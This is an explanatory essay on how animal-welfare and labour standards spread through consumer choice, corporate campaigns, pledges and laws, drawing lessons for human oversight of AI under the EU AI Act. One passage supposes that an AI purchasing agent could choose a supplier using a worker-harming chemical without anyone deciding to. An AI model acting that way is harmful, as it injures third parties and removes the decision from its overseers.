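# How cage-free and labor standards spread, and what that implies for human oversight of AI

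## The question, the levers and the terms

An ethical standard for a product is a rule about how firms make it: how much room a hen gets, who takes money from a mine, whether a sewing floor has a fire exit. Three such standards have spread widely since 2005. Food companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, electronics makers report where their metals come from, and clothing brands have signed contracts on safety at the factories that sew for them. Advocates often cite these cases as proof that standards spread through company campaigns, purchasing rules and laws, with little help from shoppers' choices. If that is right, the cases may hold lessons for artificial intelligence (AI), where one proposed standard is human oversight, meaning that people can check what a system does and stop it.

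Most people say they dislike cages, sweatshops and minerals whose sale funds wars, but few pay to avoid them. In the United States, 78% of the public would prefer to buy cage-free eggs, according to *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates. Yet Caputo et al. (2023) found that 55% of US consumers choose mainly by price and do not distinguish caged eggs from cage-free ones. In California, where voters chose to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, NC State (2022) put cage-free eggs at only 14% of consumption. Economists call this difference between how people vote and what they buy the vote-buy gap.

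Clothing shows much the same split. In a 1999 survey, 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it was certified as not made in a sweatshop. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015), in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?*, cite that survey and then test what shoppers actually do, using display signs in 111 Banana Republic outlet stores. A sign about fair working conditions raised sales of a $130 women's suit by about 14% but had no detectable effect on sales of $18 yoga pants or $12 T-shirts. Each item had the same price in every store, so some shoppers do respond, at least when the better choice costs nothing extra. When Ravi and Teitelbaum (2025), in *Fast fashion or clean clothes?*, asked 2,014 US consumers to choose between garments in a survey, enthusiasm for most ethical labels declined as prices rose, with the exception of labels for freedom from child exploitation.

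There is less evidence on minerals. In a survey by the chipmaker Intel, about 70% of millennials said they would avoid companies that harm society, but Innovation Forum's *Will Intel's conflict-free computers engage the millennial consumer?* says there is little evidence that people buy on that basis.

The share of US hens living outside cages still rose from 6% in 2015 to 46% in the latest figure Faunalytics gives. Shoppers who buy mostly on price can hardly explain a rise that large, so the question is what does.

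### The three cases

Commercial egg farms mostly kept hens in battery cages, which give each bird less than half a square foot (Mendez and Peacock, 2023, *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*). Campaigners wanted cage-free housing, where hens can move about. US food companies began promising it in 2005, but most of the promises date from 2015 or later.

Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo raised money from the trade in tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold, which are used in phones and computers. Activists wanted manufacturers to trace and publish their sources, and in 2010 the US Congress required this in section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, as Which?'s *The hidden cost of your smartphone* recounts.

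In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Unions wanted independent inspectors in the factories and a legal duty on brands to support repairs. Within weeks, clothing companies began to sign a contract that provided for both, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

### Six levers

We use "lever" to mean a way of making firms adopt a standard. We distinguish six levers because they differ in who has to act, whom they bind, and what a firm risks by refusing.

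| Lever | Who acts | Whom it binds | What a firm that refuses faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer choice | Individual shoppers | Nobody | Lost sales, if enough shoppers notice and care |
| Corporate campaign | Advocacy groups, one company at a time | The company that gives in, through its own pledge | Protests, bad press, shareholder pressure |
| Binding agreement | Companies and another party, such as a union | Only those who sign | Public pressure before it signs; arbitration or a lawsuit if it signs and then defaults |
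| Purchasing rule | A government, university or other institution | Firms that want to supply it | Loss of that customer |
| Disclosure rule | A legislature or regulator | Every firm the law covers | A penalty for failing to report, and none for the practice itself |
| Sales ban | A legislature, or voters in a referendum | Every firm that sells in the jurisdiction | Loss of that market, and penalties if it sells there regardless |

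An example shows how they work. Suppose garden centers sell leather gloves for $10 a pair, and the leather comes from foreign tanneries that use a cheap chemical that scars their workers' lungs. An available, safer process would add 60 cents a pair.

With consumer choice, one brand offers a safely tanned glove for $10.60 and hopes shoppers will buy it. In a corporate campaign, an advocacy group asks the biggest garden-center chain for a meeting and, when the chain stalls, pickets its stores until it publishes a pledge to sell only safely tanned gloves by 2030. A pledge is a company's public promise to meet a standard by a set date, and courts usually won't enforce it. The tannery workers' union might instead hold out for a binding agreement, a contract with the chain that lets the union go to an arbitrator if nothing has changed by 2030.

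The city parks department, which buys 20,000 pairs of gloves a year, can write a purchasing (or procurement) rule and take bids only from suppliers that use the safer process. A disclosure rule would make every glove seller report which chemical its tanneries use, but a seller could report the harmful one and keep using it. A sales ban would stop shops in the state from selling gloves made with the chemical, wherever the tannery is. A production ban covers only goods made inside the jurisdiction, so it would have no effect in this example, where every tannery is abroad.

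A campaign may end in a pledge, a contract or a bill in the state legislature, and a company that expects a ban has less reason to resist a pledge. Because the levers interact in this way, it is hard to tell afterwards which one caused a change.

### Credence qualities, chokepoints and outcomes

Economists call a feature a credence quality when buyers cannot check it before or after the purchase. A shopper can see a glove's color before buying it and will learn within a season whether the seams hold, but even years of use won't show how the tannery treated the leather. Hainmueller and Hiscox explain that this hurts honest firms because a company that pays for better conditions can advertise them, but a competitor can make the same claim without spending anything. An outside certifier can fix this by labeling products that have the hidden quality, provided that buyers trust the certifier.

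A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain where a few firms handle most of the trade, so a rule applied there affects the rest of the chain. If forty brands sell gardening gloves and three tanneries supply nearly all the leather, changing the three tanneries is far easier than changing forty brands or several million gardeners.

Adoption is how many firms take up a standard, and outcome is what changes for those the standard is meant to protect. If every tannery switched chemicals, adoption would be complete, but the workers could still be coughing because the new process produces more dust. A campaign group counts a cage-free pledge as fulfilled once the company announces that all its eggs come from cage-free farms. This measures adoption, and finding out whether the hens are better off requires separate evidence.

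### Human oversight and the AI supply chain

Human oversight means that people have the authority, information and time to check, correct or stop what an AI system does. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires a version of this for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

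Oversight is itself a credence quality. A person denied a bank loan cannot tell whether an employee weighed the software's recommendation or approved it without review. The gap between adoption and outcome is wide here too. A bank can appoint an overseer, train her and give her a stop button, and she may still rubber-stamp whatever the system suggests instead of exercising independent judgment, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns.

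The AI supply chain consists of the firms and workers that supply data, chips, computing power, models and applications, together with the organizations that use them. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. One organization trains a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and a healthcare company adapts it using records from two unrelated hospitals. The app therefore has four contributors, not counting the suppliers of chips and computing power. The paper compares the way such contributions blend to soup rather than Lego bricks. An egg comes from one barn, but one cannot easily work out from a finished model what each contributor put in.

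The two roles that matter most for oversight are the developer, which builds an AI model or system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own operations. In the medical example, the healthcare company is a developer and a clinic that uses the app is a deployer. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. Reed and colleagues instead reserve "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model, and call the organization that ends up using it the "user".

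Knowledge is scattered along the chain. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. The organizations at the other end know how they use the models but may never hear of the weaknesses.

The AI supply chain seems to have chokepoints. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organizations and other actors. Among companies, the best-connected tenth hold about 80% of the links. Chips and computing hardware are the most concentrated part of the chain. That part includes 740 companies, but the links are as concentrated as they would be if about 18 firms shared them equally. These figures count reported relationships, not the money that changes hands, and the search started from 36 large model makers, which biases the map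 toward them. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration, if anything.

A chokepoint offers reach, but oversight also requires knowing how people use AI systems. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is at the far upstream end of the supply chain, so a condition on its sales could in principle affect almost everyone downstream, but TSMC cannot see whether a loan officer reads the recommendation on her screen. US federal agencies and the military, as buyers near the opposite end, have less reach but can see much better how their own staff use the systems.

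The "AI supply chain", which produces AI, is easy to confuse with the use of AI to run ordinary supply chains. Hopkins and colleagues keep the two apart, and the difference has grown more important as companies adopt AI agents, systems that take a goal from a person and work out the steps themselves. An agent can call on other AI systems for help, and it can start transactions and make payments on its own, as Reed and colleagues note. If the garden-center chain told an agent to keep gloves in stock at the lowest cost, the agent would pick the tannery, place the order and pay, and it could settle on the cheap chemical without any person having decided to. To oversee the agent, someone at the company would have to be able to see the order and cancel it in time, which depends partly on whether the agent's developer built in a way to do so. The sections on AI therefore cover oversight of both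 the chain that produces AI and the chains that AI agents run.

### Evidence that a lever caused a change

The easiest evidence to get is timing. If the garden-center chain publishes its pledge a week after the pickets arrive, the pickets look like the cause. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge made this kind of argument about eggs in 2018, in work that Faunalytics summarizes. Many large companies had announced cage-free pledges right after campaigns against them, some in joint press releases with the campaigners, and new pledges were lacking when there were no campaigns. This is decent evidence that campaigns produced pledges, but much weaker evidence that the pledges moved hens out of cages, because other things were changing too. Mendez and Peacock point out that in 2015, the year the wave of pledges began, California put into force two measures that together affected egg producers across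 the country.

A comparison group, made up of firms, shops or countries that resemble the ones under pressure but did not face the lever, helps to separate causes that occur together. Hainmueller and Hiscox had the cleanest kind, because they assigned stores at random. They sorted the outlet stores into blocks by features such as size and past sales, then randomly assigned the stores in each block to get a sign about working conditions, a sign about fashion or no sign. A difference in suit sales is therefore hard to attribute to anything but the sign or luck. Luck is not negligible here, since the 90% confidence interval for the 14% effect runs from 2% to 26%.

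Researchers can't randomly assign laws or national campaigns, so they rely on statistics. Mendez and Peacock studied 44 countries from 2006 to 2018 and tested whether the share of hens outside cages rose within a country as companies there made more cage-free pledges, after accounting for cage laws and bird flu. They also tested for reverse causation, since a company may find it easy to promise cage-free eggs when its suppliers are already rebuilding their barns, and found no sign of it. They have moderate confidence in their result and disclose a connection between their affiliations and The Humane League, which campaigns for such pledges.

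Measuring a lever's effect also requires estimating what would have happened without it. If the safer tanning process was getting cheaper every year, the tanneries might have switched without any pickets. Such alternative outcomes cannot be observed, and estimates of them can be imprecise. One model of US egg production, which Mendez and Peacock review, used consumer demand, price gaps, bird flu and past trends to estimate production without company pledges, and credited the pledges with 2.1 to 10 percentage points of cage-free production by 2018. The AI Act's oversight duties do not take effect until December 2027, so this comparison is not yet possible for them, and forecasts of what they will achieve have to rely on older cases like these.

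## What shoppers did about cage-free eggs

In November 2018, Californians passed Proposition 12, a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, with 7,551,434 votes, or 62.7% (UC Law SF, 2018). Stores already sold cage-free eggs for roughly $1 more a dozen, but most shoppers didn't buy them.

### How wide the gap was

The 14% share that NC State reported comes from *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025), which took it from Nielsen scanner data on store sales. The paper gives no year for the 14%, but the share was 15% in its detailed data for 2018. All 877 stores in the 2018 sample sold both kinds of egg, so a lack of cage-free eggs on the shelves can't explain the low share. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more a dozen on average.

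*Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare* (Woolley, 2026), a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the cage-free share higher, at 25%, using Nielsen data for the same year. Another 5% of eggs carried labels such as "pasture-raised". Woolley could identify the housing system for only about half of the egg products, and if most of the rest came from caged hens, the true share would be closer to 14%. Both studies cover eggs sold in stores and leave out restaurants and packaged foods.

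The gap between votes and purchases was 38 or 49 percentage points, depending on which share one uses. It was wider in 2008, when 63.5% of voters backed Proposition 2, an earlier California measure against cages. At the time, cage-free and organic eggs together made up less than 10% of the state's egg sales, according to Malone and Lusk (2016).

### What shoppers would pay

Sales figures show what people bought at one price. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk surveyed 2,037 US egg eaters in November 2017 to estimate what they would buy at other prices. *Consumer Beliefs, Knowledge, and Willingness-to-Pay for Sustainability-Related Poultry Production Practices* (Lusk, 2018), a report for a research foundation and two industry groups, gives the full results. *Consumer preferences for cage-free eggs and impacts of retailer pledges* (Lusk, 2019) is the journal version.

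Each person chose twelve times between two pictured cartons, and could also choose to buy neither. The cartons ranged in price from $0.99 to $4.99 a dozen and differed in egg color, packaging and labels. Because the cage-free label appeared at many prices and with many other features, Lusk could estimate how much the label itself was worth to different people. The figures below are for the roughly one quarter of the sample who saw no information about hen housing beforehand.

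Half of the shoppers would pay no more than $0.30 extra for a dozen cage-free eggs. The mean was much higher, at $1.16, because a minority would pay far more. Almost 60% would pay less than $0.40, but a third would pay more than $1 and about a quarter more than $3. Lusk used these estimates to predict what share of shoppers would choose cage-free eggs over caged ones.

| Cage-free premium per dozen | Share choosing cage-free, if the eggs are otherwise identical | Share choosing cage-free, if those eggs are brown and the caged ones are white with "natural" and "omega-3" labels |
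|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 41% |
| $0.50 | 45% | 31% |
| $1.00 | 33% | 26% |

At a premium of about $1, then, a quarter to a third of shoppers should buy cage-free. That share is near Woolley's figure for California and about twice the figure from Vukina and colleagues. Lusk acknowledges that people tend to overstate what they would pay in surveys, and he tried to limit this by telling respondents not to pick an expensive carton unless they really would buy it.

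He also modeled a store that sells caged eggs at $0.99 and cage-free eggs at $1.79, and then stops selling the caged eggs. The share of shoppers who buy no eggs rises from 4% to 17%, which is a good reason for a retailer to hesitate before dropping caged eggs.

### Free riding

One explanation of the gap is that a shopper may reasonably think the premium for cage-free eggs is worth paying under a ban on cages but not when she is choosing for herself. Californians each eat about 300 eggs a year, roughly what one hen lays, so a person who switches to cage-free eggs improves the housing of about one hen. Under a ban she pays the same premium, but so does everyone else, and housing improves for tens of millions of hens. Economists call it free riding when people don't pay for something that benefits everyone because their own contribution would make little difference.

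Vukina and colleagues put this into a model. Suppose a shopper feels a loss worth *λ* dollars for every dozen caged eggs that anyone buys, herself included, and that cage-free eggs cost *P* dollars more per dozen. Switching spares her one such loss, so she switches only if *λ* is greater than *P*. If *N* other people each buy a dozen caged eggs, a ban spares her *N* + 1 losses for the same price, so she votes for it if *λ* is greater than *P*/(*N* + 1). With a premium of $1.37 and 1,000 other buyers, the threshold for switching is $1.37 and the threshold for voting yes is about a seventh of a cent. A shopper whose *λ* falls between these thresholds buys caged eggs and votes to ban them, without being confused or hypocritical.

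The model implies that the gap should be wider where the premium is larger and narrower where more people don't care about hens. Vukina and colleagues found both patterns across 18,837 California precincts, using registration with right-leaning parties as a stand-in for not caring. This supports the model only weakly, because conservative precincts would probably vote against a ban whatever caused the gap, and a larger premium reduces cage-free sales under almost any theory. The price effect was also small, at about one percentage point for a typical difference in premium. A single statewide vote can't test the prediction most specific to free riding, which is that the gap grows with the number of voters.

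Woolley puts a dollar value on each side of the gap. The first step uses store sales to estimate how much shoppers privately valued the cage-free label. The median was $0.11 a dozen, while the average premium was $1.06. The second step estimates how much a ban would cost a typical buyer of caged eggs per year in each of 19,061 precincts, and compares that cost with how the precinct voted.

In the raw data, the cost made no difference to the vote. Woolley attributes this to neighborhoods with a taste for high-end food, which have both higher premiums and more sympathy for hens, so the two effects cancel out. To separate them, Woolley used only the price differences that follow from how supermarket chains stock their other stores. With this method, each extra dollar of yearly cost lowered the yes vote among caged-egg buyers by roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points, a range that covers two slightly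 different estimates in the dissertation.

Woolley used this sensitivity to calculate that the median voter would turn against the ban if it cost more than about $20 per person per year. Around $17 of that is the value people place on better housing for all the hens, including those that lay other people's eggs, and the remaining $3 or so is the value they get from the eggs they buy themselves.

At 25 dozen eggs a year, that comes to $0.80 a dozen in total, of which about $0.12 is private. Suppose cage-free eggs cost $0.50 more a dozen. A typical shopper would buy caged eggs, because the extra cost exceeds the $0.12 private value, but she would vote to ban them, because the ban is worth $0.80 a dozen to her. Over a year, switching to cage-free eggs on her own would leave her $9.50 worse off, while the ban would leave her $7.50 better off.

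But the actual premium was about twice that. At $1.06 a dozen, a ban costs her $26.50 a year, more than the $20 it is worth to her, so she should vote no. Proposition 12 could still pass because voters differ and some were already paying for better eggs. Woolley assumes this group, about 30% of egg buyers, all voted yes. The other 33 points of the 63% yes vote then had to come from the 70% who bought caged eggs, which means about 47% of them voted for the ban. If only 14% of voters were buying cage-free eggs, the same arithmetic gives 57%. So it is unclear whether most buyers of caged eggs voted to ban them, although a very large number certainly did.

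Woolley's model implies that 64% of Californian adults valued the ban at more than it cost them, close to the actual vote. Woolley presents this as an independent check, but he built the model from those same precinct votes, so the match shows little. A more serious limit is that the $17 is just the gap between the value implied by people's votes and the value implied by their purchases. Woolley accepts that it could reflect concern for hens, the pleasure of voting for a good cause, or something else. A voter who wrongly believed she already bought cage-free eggs would expect the ban to cost her nothing, and her yes vote would raise the $17.

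### Misinformation

Such voters may be common. WATTAgNet's *Why don't consumers buy the eggs that they voted for?* describes a 2015 survey in which Lusk asked people to explain the gap between votes and purchases. Of those who offered an answer, 59% thought that shoppers don't realize their eggs come from caged hens. These are guesses about other people, but people's answers about their own shopping also suggest that some don't know which eggs they buy. In the 2017 survey, 16% listed cage-free eggs among the kinds they normally buy, yet almost a third of those who saw no extra information said that at least half of their eggs came from cage-free hens. Lusk notes that some of them may have been trying to look good.

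In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (2019), Paul, Lusk and colleagues tested several explanations in a laboratory with real food and real money. As Lusk describes in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, participants first chose among a cookie made with caged eggs, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They then voted, in groups of about five or about fifty, on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

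About 80% of the people who had picked the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it. The gap therefore can't be explained by shoppers and voters being different people, such as vegans voting on eggs they never buy. The share is also far above the 47% or 57% for California, perhaps because people give up so little when one cookie is banned.

Some participants got much clearer information about which eggs were in which cookie. If misinformation fully explained the gap between votes and purchases, this should have closed it. There was some sign that the information mattered, but the share voting for a ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the market share of the cage-free cookie. The paper calls this "qualified support" for the misinformation explanation. *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, a thesis on the same experiment, finds no strong support for any explanation.

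Free riding was a weaker explanation for the gap between votes and purchases. If people vote for a ban because it affects more animals than one purchase does, the gap should be wider in groups of fifty than in groups of five, but it was narrower. Paul and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence for the free-riding, or public-good, explanation.

This result is weaker evidence against free riding than it may appear. In the model from Vukina and colleagues, a person in a group of five caged-egg buyers votes yes if her concern for hens is worth more than a fifth of the premium. In a group of fifty, the threshold is a fiftieth. A gap should therefore appear in both groups, as it did. Moving from five to fifty changes only the votes of people whose concern lies between the two thresholds. There may have been few of them, which could explain why the gap did not grow, but not why it shrank.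 A vote about fifty cookies is also poor evidence of how people would vote on a law that covers twelve billion eggs a year.

Lusk is left with a third possibility, that people simply have different preferences in the two settings, more public-minded when they vote and more selfish when they shop. He admits this is not very satisfying intellectually.

*Effect of Information Displays on Cage-free and Organic Egg Sales* describes another test of misinformation, in which two real supermarkets put up signs about the different kinds of eggs. The signs did not cause a large shift to cage-free or organic eggs, although total egg sales went up.

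### What would decide between them

The two explanations differ most in what they imply for a shopper who knows exactly what she is buying. If misinformation causes the gap, she should either switch to cage-free eggs or stop supporting the ban. Researchers could inform a random half of a large group of shoppers, track the group's purchases and votes, and see whether the gap nearly disappears among the informed half. The cookie experiment was a small version of this test, and much of the gap remained.

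If free riding explains why shoppers buy caged eggs but vote against them, well-informed shoppers should keep doing both, but many should accept a conditional offer. A store could propose to stop selling caged eggs and charge everyone $0.50 more a dozen if 60% of its customers agree. Someone who refuses to pay the extra $0.50 alone might well agree to pay it if everyone else does too. A shopper who was merely misinformed should find the offer no more attractive than the cage-free carton already on the shelf.

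For now, misinformation probably accounts for part of the gap, and free riding is a plausible but unproven explanation for much of the rest.

### The best case for consumer choice

The strongest evidence that shoppers do have an effect comes from fair trade coffee. For *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira put either a fair trade label or a meaningless one on bulk coffee in a US grocery chain. Sales of the two most popular coffees rose by almost 10% with the fair trade label. Sales of the more expensive one held steady when its price went up by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price went up by 9%. As with the signs about working conditions in clothing stores, the people who responded were mostly already buying the pricier product.

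Publicity can also affect egg sales. Lusk (2010), in *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California*, used scanner data from San Francisco and Oakland for the months before the 2008 vote. Demand for cage-free and organic eggs grew over that period and responded to newspaper articles about the measure. Both cities are unusually liberal, so the effect may have been smaller elsewhere.

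The largest example is in Europe. Since 2004 the European Union has required a code on each egg that shows how the hen was kept, and free-range eggs have since become the majority of those sold in British shops. The labels probably helped, since shoppers can't tell how a hen was kept by looking at the egg or eating it. But several British supermarkets stopped selling caged eggs during the same period, and the EU banned the barest cages in 2012, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from shoppers' choices.

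Buyers of free-range and cage-free eggs often believe the eggs are healthier, safer and more natural, according to *Consumer perception of egg production review* (2026) by Compassion in Food Business, which campaigns for farm animal welfare. In the 2017 survey, people who ranked animal welfare among their top concerns would pay much more for cage-free eggs. Yet when Lusk compared how different beliefs about the eggs, such as their health, taste and safety, affected what people would pay, the belief that cage-free hens live better had the smallest effect.

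Better information may weaken demand for cage-free eggs. Britwum, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Information Change Consumer Beliefs and Valuation of Cage-Free Egg Systems?*, ran an experiment with financial incentives in which US consumers valued different kinds of eggs before and after reading facts about them. Participants initially overestimated the welfare and nutritional benefits of cage-free eggs, but did so less after reading the facts. Their belief in the benefits of pasture-raised and organic eggs grew stronger. These results suggest that some better-informed shoppers would buy fewer cage-free eggs, or choose pasture-raised or organic eggs instead, whereas the misinformation explanation assumes that they would buy more cage-free eggs.

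Shoppers' choices could still explain part of the rise in cage-free farming. When Lusk ran his survey, fewer than a fifth of US hens were cage-free, and he predicted that a quarter to a third of shoppers would choose cage-free eggs even if they cost $1 more. But 46% of hens are now cage-free, and shoppers' choices alone would produce that share only if the premium fell to about $0.50 and caged eggs carried no attractive labels.

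## How campaigns won cage-free pledges from companies

Shoppers' choices leave much of the rise in cage-free farming unexplained, and advocates credit corporate campaigns for it. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) reports that more than 2,700 companies worldwide have pledged to go cage-free. Bollard and Buckland both work at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds such campaigns, so they are not neutral judges of the results.

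### From a private request to a public pledge

Campaigners usually target companies that buy eggs rather than the farms that produce them. Most people can't name a big egg producer, and producers at first resisted campaigners' demands. As Mendez and Peacock recount, US groups turned in the early 2000s to restaurants, caterers and grocery chains. These companies have brands to protect, and the largest can influence their suppliers. A farm that goes cage-free has to build new barns or convert old ones, which takes several years and costs an estimated $30 to $40 a hen. That investment is easier to justify when a big customer has promised to buy the eggs.

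The group then asks the company for a meeting and proposes a policy. The policy's wording matters. Companies readily say they care about animals, which nobody can check, but they are warier of a policy that names a standard, a date, and the products and countries it covers. Sodexo and Aramark, two of the three largest institutional catering companies, made pledges in 2012 and 2013 that covered eggs in the shell but not liquid egg. They did not add liquid egg until 2015.

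If the talks fail, the group can give the company a deadline and then go public. It may picket stores, buy newspaper advertisements, collect signatures or release undercover footage from farms that supply the company. Supporters who own shares can also put pressure on management.

Most companies that pledge never face a pressure campaign. In the data that Mendez and Peacock compiled, pledges outnumber campaigns by more than five to one. Some of the companies that weren't targeted acted on their own initiative, and others agreed in private talks. Campaigns may still have influenced them, since a chain that has seen protesters outside a competitor's stores knows it could face the same if it refuses.

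After a company makes a pledge, advocacy groups record it on a public website, ChickenWatch, with its deadline and the countries it covers. They then compare the company's progress reports with its pledge, and may resume their pressure if the company misses a deadline. Animal Equality's *Kroger's reputation is on Keith's watch* (November 2026) asked supporters to lobby one executive who helps present the grocery chain Kroger as socially responsible.

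### Costco in 2015

Whole Foods and two smaller retailers made the first full US pledges in 2005. Over the next ten years, most companies that pledged were niche businesses or promised to switch only some of their eggs. Pledges became more frequent in early 2015, when Sodexo and Aramark extended theirs to all egg products and their competitor Compass made a similar promise. McDonald's, Walmart, Kroger, Denny's and Nestlé pledged between 2015 and 2017.

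Mendez and Peacock's most detailed case is the warehouse chain Costco. Advocacy groups tried to negotiate with Costco and failed. In 2015 a coalition of them began a public campaign with protests, newspaper advertisements, petitions and shareholder action, and published undercover footage from Costco's supply chain. Costco pledged to go cage-free that December. By September 2018, 89% of the shell eggs it sold in the United States were cage-free, which affected about 9.6 million hens a year.

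The order of events suggests the campaign worked, because a company that already planned to go cage-free would have had little reason to let the talks fail. But other large buyers were making the same promise in the same months, and Costco might have soon joined them anyway. Founders Pledge estimated that a US campaign by The Humane League, one of the main groups involved, brought a pledge forward by a year to a year and a half on average. Even a one-year difference at Costco would matter for 9.6 million hens, but that effect is much smaller than if Costco would never have pledged without the campaign.

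### When a company gives in

Tyler Johnston, who used to work on corporate campaigns at The Humane League, has proposed that companies give in to a campaign when they expect holding out to cost them at least as much as complying.

Suppose a chain of 400 breakfast restaurants has sales of $800 million a year and uses five million dozen eggs. Cage-free eggs cost $0.40 more a dozen, so complying would cost $2 million a year. The managers think a campaign has a 50% chance of catching on, which would cut sales by 2%, or $16 million. The chain loses 20 cents of profit on each dollar of lost sales, so a successful campaign would cost it $3.2 million, and the expected loss is $1.6 million. The managers also expect to spend $0.5 million a year on lawyers, publicity and their own time. Holding out therefore has an expected cost of $2.1 million, slightly more than complying, so the chain agrees to go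 cage-free.

| Yearly figures for the invented chain | Strong campaign | Few customers care | Strong campaign, higher egg premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the campaign catches on | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Expected loss of profit | $1.6 million | $0.32 million | $1.6 million |
| Lawyers, publicity and managers' time | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| **Cost of holding out** | **$2.1 million** | **$0.82 million** | **$2.1 million** |
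| Cage-free premium per dozen | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| **Cost of complying** | **$2 million** | **$2 million** | **$3 million** |
| Decision | Gives in | Holds out | Holds out |

Johnston calls the rule an oversimplification based on experience and speculation, not data. Managers sometimes act on conscience, and they can only guess what a campaign will cost them. Giving in may earn a company good publicity or mark it as an easy target for the next group. The rule fits eggs well because the cost of complying is modest and limited, since the company only pays somewhat more for one ingredient. Johnston doubts this is true of AI companies, which could lose far more by falling behind a competitor.

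The middle column of the table shows why public opinion matters even if few people buy cage-free eggs. A store loses nothing when a shopper picks the cheaper carton, but a restaurant loses the sale of the whole meal, including the coffee and pancakes, when a diner is disgusted by a video and eats elsewhere. In the example, a sales drop of only 2% would make the threat serious, and the threat can work even if managers fear the drop but never see it.

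Campaigners make this threat openly. The Humane League's *THESE HOUSEHOLD BRANDS BROKE THEIR WORD* (2026) cites a figure that 85% of Americans oppose keeping hens in cages, and warns food manufacturers that their customers are paying attention. Kroger, however, has said it is behind schedule because its customers have been slow to buy more cage-free eggs. Both can be true because of the vote-buy gap, in which people oppose cages but still buy eggs from caged hens.

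### How much each pledge changed

Whether pledges move hens out of cages is a separate question, and Mendez and Peacock have made the most careful attempt to answer it. For each of 44 countries in each year from 2006 to 2018, they modeled the share of hens outside cages roughly like this:

*share* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *pledges* + *β*₂ × *law* + *β*₃ × *flu* + year effect + country effect + error

Here *pledges* is the number of pledges covering the country by that year, *law* is 1 if a cage ban is in force and 0 if not, and *flu* is the number of birds killed in bird flu outbreaks. The year effect accounts for anything that changed everywhere at once, and the country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as how much their people care about hens. Mendez and Peacock added each country's averages to the model to separate those differences from the effect of pledges, so *β*₁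 reflects what happened within a country as its pledges accumulated. They also fitted a curve instead of a straight line, because a share can't go below 0% or above 100%.

They found that one more pledge raised a country's cage-free share by 0.035 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.06. This small effect can still reach many hens, because companies make many pledges and egg industries are large. In Canada, 16 food businesses made new pledges in 2017. At 0.035 points each, those pledges would add 0.56 points to the cage-free share, or about 147,000 of Canada's 26 million hens.

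Mendez and Peacock checked for reverse causation by using pressure campaigns as an instrument, meaning something that affects pledges and can affect the outcome only through them. Protesters almost never target egg farms, so any effect of campaigns on hens should come from food companies responding to them. They found no problem, so they left campaigns out of the main estimate.

The check's margin of error was so wide that it could have missed a bias about as large as the effect itself. Campaigners may also prefer countries where cage-free farming is already growing quickly, which would make campaigns a poor instrument.

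The result also depends on fitting a curve to the data. With a straight line, the estimate fell to 0.014 points per pledge and was no longer statistically significant. Mendez and Peacock have good technical reasons for preferring the curve, but a more robust effect would have appeared in both versions. Surprisingly, cage laws had no statistically significant effect in the main model.

Other problems come from the data. Most countries publish no figures on the price premium for cage-free eggs, so the model can't rule out that a change in premiums encouraged farmers to switch while companies were pledging. The model counts a promise from Walmart the same as one from a small restaurant group, which probably makes the average effect look smaller. It also stops in 2018, before many pledges were due.

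Both researchers belonged to The Humane League's research arm when they planned the study, and that arm provided the first funding. They published their analysis plan in advance and later released their code and nearly all of their data, so readers can check the work.

By a rough calculation, which Mendez and Peacock do not make, the pledges could explain anything from a fifth to all of the rise in US cage-free housing between the end of 2014 and the end of 2022. Nearly 500 companies with US operations had pledged by 2022. At 0.035 points each, they would account for 17.5 points of cage-free housing, with a confidence interval from 5 to 30. The actual rise was about 24 points. This calculation assumes that an average across 44 countries applies to the United States, which it may not.

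Earlier estimates are no more precise. Sarek used a model to estimate that pledges accounted for 2.1 to 10 percentage points of the roughly 16% of US eggs that were cage-free by 2018. The high figure is roughly what remained after subtracting the other causes in the model. Sarek treated it as an upper limit because causes missing from the model, such as state laws, could account for some of it. The low figure assumes that campaigns only made companies pledge sooner, by Founders Pledge's estimate of about a year.

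Šimčikas instead estimated how much each dollar achieved. Mendez and Peacock report the estimate as between 9 and 120 years of chicken life improved for every dollar that advocacy groups spent on winning pledges. The range covers both laying hens and chickens raised for meat, so it can't be compared directly with the other two estimates. All three estimates agree on the direction of the effect, but none establishes its size precisely.

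### Which promises companies kept

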